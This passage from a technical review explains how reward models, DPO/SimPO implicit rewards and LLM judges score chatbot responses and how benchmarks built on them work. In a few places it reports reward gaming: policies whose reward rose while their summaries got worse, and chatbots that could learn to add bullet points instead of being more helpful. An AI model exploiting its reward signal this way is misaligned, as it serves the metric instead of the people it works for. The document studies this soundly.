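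The researchers then used each of 17 reward models to train the same chatbot with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the chatbot, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. The chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60, as long as they suited the training setup. Above a fairly low threshold, a more accurate reward model made little difference.

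Some of the top-scoring reward models produced much worse results when they had been built from a different starting model than the policy, or when their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. These mismatches mattered much less for best-of-n, where the policy doesn't change. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good PPO training. They advise developers to adapt a leading model's training recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the model itself.

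Malik and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a reward model can rank a policy's responses correctly but still provide a weak training signal if it gives them nearly equal scores. Accuracy doesn't capture this, because it depends only on which response scored higher.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and the general language model Qwen3-14B. The two scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each to train the same chatbot, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose throughout training in both cases, but on separate tests the chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

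Their explanation is that a reward model can pick the right response for the wrong reason. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and contains a bulleted list, while the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. The reward model correctly prefers the first, but its stated reason is the bullet points. A benchmark counts this verdict as correct, but a chatbot trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

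A reward model's verdict between two responses can reveal very little about how the model reached it. If good responses often have bullet points, a model that prefers bullet points will often choose correctly, and training that checks only the verdict will reinforce that preference. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons with written comments, rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. But the share of its correct verdicts with a faulty reason also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%.

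Lai and colleagues propose measuring this with a fidelity score, the share of items on which the reward model gets both the verdict and the reason right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro first writes a reference explanation for each item, based on the correct label or, for HelpSteer3, on the human comments. Gemini then checks whether the reward model's explanation mentions the same decisive factors.

The first two rows of the table show the correlations Lai and colleagues report between the benchmark results of seven reward models and the average test scores of the chatbots trained with them. The last two rows show the correlations without RRM-32B, recalculated from the published scores.

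| Measure | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of verdicts, seven models | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity score, seven models | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy of verdicts, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity score, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

RRM-32B produced poor training results that its accuracy did not predict. But the large gap between accuracy and the fidelity score as predictors depends heavily on that one model. Without it, accuracy predicts the results fairly well, and six models are too few to show that the fidelity score is better. The accuracies also range only from 73% to 76% on HelpSteer3, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

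The fidelity score also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which writes the reference explanations and checks the others against them. People checked 53 of its judgements and mostly agreed, with an F1 score of 0.90. However, two people can prefer the same response for different good reasons, and the label alone doesn't show which reason the original annotator had. A reward model's written explanation also may not be what determined its verdict.

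Lai and colleagues also used the check in a training method, R-Align, which rewards a verdict only if the explanation passes. Chatbots trained with the resulting 14-billion-parameter reward model averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 when the reward model had learned from verdicts alone and 53.9 before any of this training.

### Calibration

Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a reward model is. Suppose four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0. Extending the Bradley-Terry formula to four options gives the first a 53% chance of being the best. Doubling all the scores raises this to 78% without changing the order, so accuracy stays the same. A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when it gives its top choice a 70% chance, it should be right about 70% of the time. Calibration matters if a developer uses the probability to decide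 which close calls to send to a person.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured calibration on RewardBench 2. They grouped predictions by their stated probability and compared the average probability in each group with the share of correct choices. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because in these categories a small error can make a whole answer wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

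Each of these items has one correct response, so the test doesn't show whether a reward model predicts a 60% preference when people split 60 to 40.

### Whose preferences a reward model encodes

A reward model gives each response one score, regardless of who reads it. If 60% of annotators prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, the scores that best fit their comparisons favour short answers for everyone, unless the prompt shows which kind of answer the user wants.

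*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust when the prompt shows which style of response the user wants. Language models wrote four responses to each request, varying features such as formality, length and technical detail. They then wrote a new prompt for each response that made that response the best fit of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, to test whether the wording changes the ranking.

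RMGAP tested 24 reward models on 1,097 sets of four responses. The best accuracy was 70.0% when models chose between two responses and 49.3% when they chose among four, where guessing would get 25%. Reward models therefore often fail to pick the response that fits a stated preference. But no real users took part, and people inspected only a fifth of the items, so RMGAP can't show which group's preferences the models have learned.

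*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers preferences that the prompt doesn't state. It uses 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the user wanted from the answer. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" response that met these criteria and a "rejected" one that avoided them. Human annotators gave the chosen responses at least 4.8 out of 5 for meeting the user's criteria and the rejected ones about 1.5. Both scored well on general quality, although the rejected responses were 0.3 to 0.7 points lower.

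The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the responses. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored between 67% and 72%, and the older InternLM2-7B reward model beat it in two of the three areas. The models had no information about the user, so even a perfect model of the average person's preferences could make mistakes. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance results to overlap between what individual users want and what people want in general.

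They also claim that their benchmark predicts how well a reward model will work in practice, but they tested this on only six reward models. The rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

Giving the reward models a user's past questions made them less accurate on average, probably because their training data contained no such histories. When a separate model first turned the history into a list of what the user was likely to want, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the results without any user information.

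## Scores taken from a language model's own probabilities

A language model can score a response without the extra layer that turns it into a reward model. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products are tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A response whose 40 tokens each had a probability of 37% has a log probability of about −40.

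A high probability only means that the text is typical of what the model writes. Prism-src, the translation metric that rated "he has only one powerful cat" above a correct translation, scored text by its probability. The methods below first train the model on comparisons, so that its probabilities also reflect preferences.

### The implicit reward in DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the reference model. For a prompt x, the policy π should produce responses y that maximise the average of

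r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here r is the reward and π_ref is the reference model. The average of the log ratio is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's. The constant β sets how strongly to penalize this divergence.

The best possible policy for this goal has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

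It raises the probabilities of high-reward responses relative to the others. Z(x) is the total of π_ref × e^(r/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to maximise equals β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

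r(x, y) = β × ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × ln Z(x)

Z(x) sums over every response the model could write, so nobody can compute it for a real chatbot. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, and Z(x) cancels out of that difference because it depends only on the prompt. The remaining term, β times the log ratio, is DPO's implicit reward.

Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The best policy gives them probabilities of 88.1% and 11.9%. Their implicit rewards are 0.5 × ln(0.881/0.5) = 0.28 and 0.5 × ln(0.119/0.5) = −0.72. Both are 0.72 lower than the actual rewards, but the difference between them is still 1.

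DPO puts the implicit reward into the ordinary reward-model loss and adjusts the chatbot to make the recorded choices more probable. The trained chatbot can then also score responses, if its reference model is available.

### SimPO's average per token

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object that DPO trains a ratio that plays no part when the chatbot answers users, because the reference model is no longer involved. They propose a reward based on the policy alone:

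r(x, y) = (β / |y|) × ln π(y|x)

This is the average log probability per token multiplied by a constant, and |y| is the number of tokens. In Meng and colleagues' tests, dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% compared with a standard DPO implementation.

Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities. If the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, training on the sum has to inflate the probabilities of long text to give that response the higher score. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the chatbot wrote long, repetitive answers. In one setup, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

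SimPO also subtracts a target margin, γ, from the difference between the two rewards:

loss = ln(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected − γ))

If the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. The second loss is the same as for a tie without a margin, so training pushes harder to separate the two scores.

### One pair of responses, four scores

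Suppose a policy assigns a log probability of −40 to response A, which has 40 tokens, and −80 to response B, which has 100 tokens. The table shows four ways to score them, leaving out β because it doesn't affect the order.

| Score | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log probabilities | −40 | −80 | A |
| Average per token | −1.0 | −0.8 | B |
| Log ratio, with reference values of −44 and −78 | 4 | −2 | A |
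| Log ratio, with −38 and −90 from a wrong reference model | −2 | 10 | B |

A has the higher sum largely because it is shorter, while B has the higher average because its tokens are more predictable. The log ratios show that training made A about 55 times as likely as before (e^4) and B about a seventh as likely (e^−2).

The last row uses a reference model that the policy was not trained from, so its log ratios mix the effect of training with unrelated differences between the two models. At β = 0.1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 65% with the right reference model and 23% with the wrong one.

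### Scoring DPO models without the reference model

Lambert and colleagues ran this comparison on RewardBench with 14 chatbots described as DPO-trained. They measured each one's accuracy first with its reference model, then with the policy's probabilities alone. All 14 were less accurate without the reference model, by 4.5 to 18 points. The table shows the change in each category for four of them.

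| Model | With reference | Without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

For 11 of the 14 models, the two largest losses were on Safety and Chat Hard. Scores on Reasoning changed much less for most, probably because many of its pairs contain the same code with one or two tokens changed. Length and general style can't affect those comparisons much.

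The Qwen chatbots are an exception on Chat, where removing the reference model raised their scores by 25 to 36 points. Their developers had not documented which reference model they used, so the test may have paired the chatbots with the wrong one. Lambert and colleagues report, without giving figures, that deliberately using a similar but incorrect reference model reduced accuracy to about the level of random guessing. The averages in this comparison are higher than on the paper's main leaderboard, where Mixtral scores 74.7, so the changes in score are more informative than the scores themselves.

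Even with a reference model, implicit rewards scored poorly on RewardBench's older test sets, which consist mostly of human preferences. The DPO models in the leaderboard's top 20 scored between 48% and 56% on them, compared with 71% to 75% for reward models with a dedicated output layer. Some of those reward models had trained on data from the same sources as the test sets, but the Starling models had not and still scored much higher than the DPO models.

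### The same data, two kinds of reward

The leaderboard compares models with different training histories, so it can't isolate the effect of the scoring method. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same comparisons, starting from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models used the usual extra layer to score responses, and the implicit ones used the DPO formula.

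The explicit reward models were generally more accurate than the implicit ones when the researchers paraphrased the test responses or translated them into another language. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were not the focus of the training data. The training labels came from AI feedback, so the experiment compares how well the two methods generalise rather than how well they agree with people.

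Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to what each reward is computed from. An explicit reward model's last layer computes the reward from an internal representation of the whole response, which can be similar for two responses with the same meaning. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Training that raises the implicit reward for "blot the stain with cold water" may therefore not raise it for "dab the mark using a cool, damp cloth". Their analysis shows that training could even lower the reward for the second response.

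They also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward model is less accurate because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, even though it could not write a single valid route itself.

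### Why a good training objective can be a poor scorer

SimPO's published results look much better than the RewardBench scores computed without a reference model. Meng and colleagues trained models from two families with both SimPO and DPO, in four setups. SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical requests. GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks, and on AlpacaEval 2 it also wrote the answers that the models' answers were compared with. The gains therefore show that an LLM judge preferred SimPO's answers, and people may not prefer them to the same extent.

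In September 2024, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained with SimPO ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, while the original ranked 36th. But this compares SimPO training with no further training, so it doesn't show that SimPO's reward is better than DPO's. SimPO training also doesn't improve every skill. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 68.7% to 50.7% after SimPO and to 49.8% after DPO.

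RewardBench tests how a model ranks existing responses, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test the responses it writes. Training can improve the model's writing without correcting its rankings, because each comparison raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's but may not raise it enough to reverse their order. Their starting probabilities depend on length, common phrasing and many other factors besides quality.

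In the earlier example, the correct reference model gives A an average log probability of −1.10 per token and B −0.78. Training raises A's average to −1.00 and lowers B's to −0.80. If people prefer A, both changes are in the right direction, but the average still ranks B first. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in a model trained with DPO. In almost half of the training pairs that its implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen response had the lower average log probability.

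RewardBench's result doesn't count directly against SimPO, because its 14 chatbots had been trained on a log ratio, and removing the reference model left a score they had not been trained on. SimPO trains the average log probability directly, and Meng and colleagues report that this average ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's reward did. However, as they increased the target margin, this accuracy kept improving, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell.

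Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' average log probabilities. Suppose the average falls from −1.0 to −1.5 for the response people preferred and from −1.2 to −2.5 for the other. The gap grows from 0.2 to 1.0, so the loss improves, but the model has become less likely to write the preferred response. The typical probability of a token in that response has dropped from 37% to 22%.

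*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) argues that this can make a model "unlearn" good answers. The paper reports tests of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, each on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. In three of the six comparisons, the model scored lower after SimPO than before preference training. Gemma 3 4B, for example, fell from 7.6 to 0.7 on Arena-Hard. With DPO, a model scored lower than before only once, by 0.1 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

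SLIME also works without a reference model, but it adds a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response and a penalty for making tokens in the rejected one extremely unlikely. It beat SimPO in all six comparisons, but the evidence is weak because LLM judges produced the scores and Afanasyev and Iov used one SimPO setting for all three models, with a margin of 0.2. Meng and colleagues had used margins of 0.3 to 1.6 and stressed that each setup needs tuning.

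### Training without a reference model

DPO and SimPO normally train the policy offline, on a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO trains it online, on new responses it generates. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) tested whether an objective like SimPO's also works online.

The log probability in SimPO's reward can be derived in much the same way as DPO's reward. If a bonus for entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over many responses, replaces the KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to e^(r/α), where r is the reward and α is the weight of the bonus. Solving for the reward gives r = α ln π(y|x) + α ln Z(x). The Z term cancels as it does in DPO, leaving the log probability without a reference model. SimPO also divides by length and adds a margin, which do not follow from this derivation, because they work in practice.

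The online experiments trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset. In each run, a separate reward model scored the summaries, and training added either a KL penalty or a length-adjusted entropy bonus. The experiments therefore test ways of regularising the policy, not SimPO's reward as a scorer. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' summaries with the dataset's reference summaries.

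With the entropy bonus, every model overoptimised at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, meaning that its reward rose while its summaries got worse. At 10⁻⁷, the 1B and 6.9B models trained stably, but the 2.8B model still failed with all six bonus weights, and halving the rate again did not help. With a KL penalty, the 2.8B model trained well at 10⁻⁶. The bonus didn't explain the successful runs, since the 1B model improved about as much without it.

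Çağatan and Akgün attribute this to the lack of a restoring force. Suppose the policy has drifted towards a 40-token summary that has a log probability of −40 under the policy and −100 under the reference model. With a weight of 0.05, the KL penalty takes 0.05 × 60 = 3 points off the reward. The entropy bonus adds 0.05 × 40/40 = 0.05 points whatever probability the reference model gives the summary, so it doesn't measure how far the policy has moved. It also grows when the policy gives a response a lower probability, so it can reward drift.

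Reversing the sign of the bonus prevented the failure in the 1B model but not in the 2.8B model. Much tighter limits on each training update did not prevent it in the 2.8B model either. The middle-sized model was, oddly, the least stable, but Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once and on one task, so this could be due to chance.

Offline training is safer partly because the policy learns only from responses already in the dataset and can't search for new ones that exploit the reward model. Çağatan and Akgün also found that during DPO training the reference model's contribution to each comparison stayed within a narrow range on average, which may be why SimPO's fixed margin can replace it. Even with offline training, their 1B model overoptimised at every margin they tried when they used SimPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits DPO. Larger margins made the problem worse. The model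 did much better at a fifth of that learning rate.

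## How a language model is used as a judge

Developers can change an LLM judge's criteria by editing its prompt instead of collecting new training data. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, estimates from earlier studies that 1,000 judgements cost roughly $10 to $50 with an LLM judge and over $1,000 with people. The actual cost of an LLM judge depends on how many times it reads each response and how much it writes.

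### One comparison from start to finish

Zheng and colleagues give an example in which a user asks about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, both answer with a list. GPT-3.5's list includes bowing and dress code, while Vicuna's includes formal meetings and indirect communication.

The judge, GPT-4, receives the question and the two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. Its instructions are to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. GPT-4 must write a short explanation, then a machine-readable code for A, B or a tie. The explanation comes first because a language model writes one token at a time, so its verdict can draw only on reasoning it has already written.

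When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred it as more detailed, citing the advice on dress code and language. When the researchers swapped the answers and sent the request again, GPT-4 gave the same reason for preferring Vicuna's answer, citing the advice on titles and eye contact. Either explanation sounds reasonable on its own.

Zheng and colleagues count an answer as the winner only if the judge prefers it in both orders of presentation. They count any other result, including the one in this comparison, as a tie.

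Running each comparison once, in random order, takes half as many judge calls. Suppose the judge picks whichever answer comes first in 30% of comparisons, and prefers model A in 70% of the others. With random order, A's expected win rate is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 64%. With the two-order rule, A wins 49% of comparisons and ties 30%, which is also 64% if a tie counts as half a win. The second call doesn't change the expected result, but it reduces the noise and shows which verdicts depend on order. The second call matters less with newer judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that LLM judges from 2026 rarely changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

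Longer conversations need a different prompt. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 each turn in a separate prompt, it sometimes misidentified the assistant's earlier reply. They got better results by showing the full conversations with both assistants in one prompt and telling GPT-4 to focus on the second question.

### Choosing between two responses or scoring one

The judge can also score a single response, for example from 1 to 10. This is much cheaper when there are many models to compare. With 20 models and 80 questions, the number of judgements is:

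| Method | Calculation | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of models, in both orders | 190 × 80 × 2 | 30,400 |
| Each model against one outside opponent, in both orders | 20 × 80 × 2 | 3,200 |
| One score per response | 20 × 80 | 1,600 |

Single scores are worse than pairwise comparisons at separating responses of similar quality, since two good answers may both get an 8. Zheng and colleagues also expected single scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes, which would make old and new scores hard to compare.

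Adding examples of good judgements to the prompt can make a judge more consistent. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict regardless of which answer came first 65% of the time without examples and 77.5% of the time with three. But the longer prompt cost four times as much, and Zheng and colleagues weren't sure whether the examples introduced new biases, so they left the examples out of their main tests.

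### Giving the judge a reference answer

A judge can be misled by the answers it is grading. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The two answers gave the total as $115 and $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the three amounts as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged the second answer correct. When asked the question separately, it gave the right total, $280.

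GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten maths questions, seeing each pair in both orders, with three different prompts. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, this fell to 6, although it sometimes copied a mistake from the answers it was grading. In the best version, which failed in 3 cases, GPT-4 first solved the problem without seeing the answers, and its solution was then added to the grading prompt as a reference answer.

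Using a reference answer requires one extra response per question, which the developer can reuse for every model being evaluated. However, the reference answer is only as good as the model that wrote it, and the test was small.

Judges used in benchmarks differ in how much they write. According to *JudgeBench* (2024), a simple judge adapted from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project on simulating human feedback, gives its preference without an explanation. The judge for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical requests, writes its own answer and analyses both responses before giving a verdict.

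### Averaging over possible scores

Judges that give whole-number scores produce many ties. G-Eval, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2023, addresses this by using the probabilities behind the score. The developer describes the task and the criteria, and the language model turns them into a list of evaluation steps. The judge then follows those steps and gives a score, usually from 1 to 5. Instead of taking the most likely score, G-Eval calculates an average weighted by probability:

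score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Suppose the judge's probabilities for two responses are as follows, with zero for scores of 1 and 2.

| Response | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | G-Eval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4 | 4.00 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |

The ordinary scores are tied, but G-Eval ranks B higher. Its score takes no more computation than an ordinary one if the developer can see the token probabilities. GPT-4 did not provide them at the time, so the researchers estimated them by sampling 20 scores per response, which takes much more computation.

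Developers still use G-Eval's method for writing prompts. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) used it to create the starting prompt for judges of bias, toxicity and personalisation in online shopping conversations.

A typed decision model, a newer kind of judge, takes a question and a fixed set of options from the developer and returns only a probability for each option. For example, the open Perplexity Decider is the language model Qwen3.8-27B with its text output replaced by a layer that scores the options. The Decider resembles a reward model, but the developer can change the question. In one of the request formats that Lukassen and colleagues tested, the model answers a separate question for each of six criteria, and the answers are averaged.

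Lukassen and colleagues found that these models were 37 times cheaper than LLM judges from 2026 and gave more consistent verdicts when the same request was repeated. But irrelevant cues, such as an emotional tone, affected their verdicts more, and the models give no explanation for a developer to check.

### Panels of judges

Several judges can vote on a response, or the developer can average their scores. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they all make the same errors, the panel is no better than one judge. Developers therefore usually combine models from different companies.

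*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed using a panel of three smaller models as judges, Command R, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which together cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. A panel of strong judges multiplies the cost instead. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, combined GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The pair's rank correlation with Arena's human votes was 0.965, compared with 0.932 for GPT-4 Turbo alone and 0.952 for Gemini alone. With only 20 models in the ranking, the improvement over Gemini could be due to chance.

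### Models trained to judge

Using a general chatbot as a judge is expensive, and the chatbot's owner may change or withdraw it. Researchers have therefore trained smaller open models as judges, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus among them. The early ones were mostly trained on judgements from a stronger model, such as GPT-3.5 for PandaLM and GPT-4 for JudgeLM, so they could also pick up that model's mistakes.

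Prometheus (2023) grades a response against criteria the developer writes. It receives the user's request, the response, a reference answer and a description of what each score from 1 to 5 means, then writes feedback followed by a score. Its training set contained about 1,000 scoring rubrics and 100,000 responses with feedback and scores from GPT-4. The variety of rubrics was meant to teach it to apply new ones instead of memorising one standard. Prometheus 2 can also choose the better of two responses.

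Newer judges learn to reason by reinforcement learning. J1, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2025, trains on pairs made so that one response is better than the other. For a maths problem, one answer is correct and the other is not. For an ordinary request, the worse response answers an altered version of the request. J1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. One version of the training rewards it only if it picks the better response in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first response would get no reward. This training doesn't require verdicts from a stronger model, but the judge learns from differences that are easy to construct, which may not be the ones people care about. The long reasoning also makes each judgement slower.

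### How verdicts become a benchmark score

A benchmark fixes the prompts, the judge and the scoring, and in most cases also the opponent.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Original judge | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2023) | 80 two-turn questions | None | GPT-4 | Average score from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (2024) | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, usually adjusted for length |
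| Arena-Hard (2024) | 500 difficult requests | An early version of GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| WildBench (2024) | 1,024 real requests | Three models of different strength | GPT-4 Turbo | Average reward from pairwise verdicts, or average single score |

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench's questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories. In one, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades both turns of each conversation, and the published score is the average of all 160 grades. GPT-4 itself scored 8.99 out of 10 in 2023, which left little room for later models to score higher.

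AlpacaEval 2 uses the probability that the judge gives to each option. If the judge gives the tested model's answer a 70% chance of being better, that answer counts as 0.7 of a win. The win rate, before the adjustment for length, is the average of these values over all the instructions.

Arena-Hard's prompts come from people who used Chatbot Arena. Li and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts, removed duplicates, longer conversations and prompts that weren't in English, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, including specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics. The selected prompts are mostly technical problems, so Arena-Hard is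 a poor guide to how people rate casual conversation.

The judge compares each model's response with the opponent's twice, once in each order, which makes 1,000 judgements per model and costs about $20. It grades its preference on a five-point scale, and a heavy defeat counts for more than a narrow one. Li and colleagues then fit the Bradley-Terry formula to the results. Because every comparison involves the same opponent, the basic formula does not change the models' ranking. It becomes useful when they add terms for length and formatting.

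WildBench takes its requests from logs of real chatbot conversations and gives the judge a checklist of questions for each one. In the pairwise version, "much better" is worth 1 point, "slightly better" 0.5 and a tie 0, with negative points for losses. A slight win turns into a tie if the winning response is much longer.

A fixed opponent becomes less useful as models improve. Suppose people would prefer model A to model B 56% of the time. If both models are about as strong as the opponent, B might beat it 50% of the time and A 56%. If both are much stronger, the Bradley-Terry formula gives win rates of about 95% and 96%. With 500 prompts, the sampling error of a win rate is about 2.2 points near 50% and 1 point near 95%, so the gap between A and B is 2.7 times the error of one win rate when the models match the opponent, and about equal to it when they are much stronger.

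Arena-Hard's maintainers have since replaced its prompts, opponent and judge. Version 2 has 500 new difficult prompts and 250 for creative writing, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. The opponent on the difficult prompts is OpenAI's o3-mini, so o3-mini scores exactly 50. The data was last updated in May 2025, according to lmarena-ai's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, but Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* lists results from January 2026. Researchers also still report MT-Bench scores in 2026, as in the tests of SLIME. It is less clear how widely they use AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, whose opponents date from 2023 and 2024.

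### Rubrics and HealthBench

General instructions such as "consider helpfulness and accuracy" leave the judge to decide what a good answer contains. A rubric instead lists specific criteria and how many points each is worth. The judge only has to decide whether the response meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria for grading responses. The criteria come from 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries, and most apply to a single conversation. Each criterion is worth from −10 to 10 points, with negative values for things a response should not do.

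Suppose a user has crushing chest pain and asks whether to take an antacid. The table shows an invented rubric and the verdicts on one response.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Says that this could be a heart attack | 6 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the antacid works | −8 | Yes | −8 |

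The response earns 6 points. The maximum is 20, the total points for the positive criteria, so the score is 30%. A single response can score below zero, but OpenAI limits the overall average to between 0 and 100%.

GPT-4.1 grades each response on one criterion at a time. A full run therefore takes around 50,000 judgements, an average of ten per response, compared with 1,000 for Arena-Hard.

OpenAI checked the grader on 34 consensus criteria that apply to many conversations and that several physicians had agreed were important. Physicians decided whether each response met the relevant criteria, and OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with theirs, using the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, and it agreed with the physicians better than the average physician did in five of the seven subject areas. This check doesn't cover the thousands of criteria written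 for individual conversations. It also doesn't show whether physicians would prefer the responses with the highest totals, since that depends on whether the criteria and weights capture what matters.

Language models can also write or revise rubrics. Kleinkop and colleagues designed a method to counter "judge drift", in which an unchanged judge comes to agree less with people because the conversations it grades have changed. They gave a strong model examples of a judge's scores with the corresponding human ratings and had it write six new rubrics and six revisions of the current one. They then tested all twelve alongside the existing prompt on a small set of rated conversations and kept the best. Revising prompts could restore performance, but no single method or schedule worked best everywhere.

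### Judgements as a training signal

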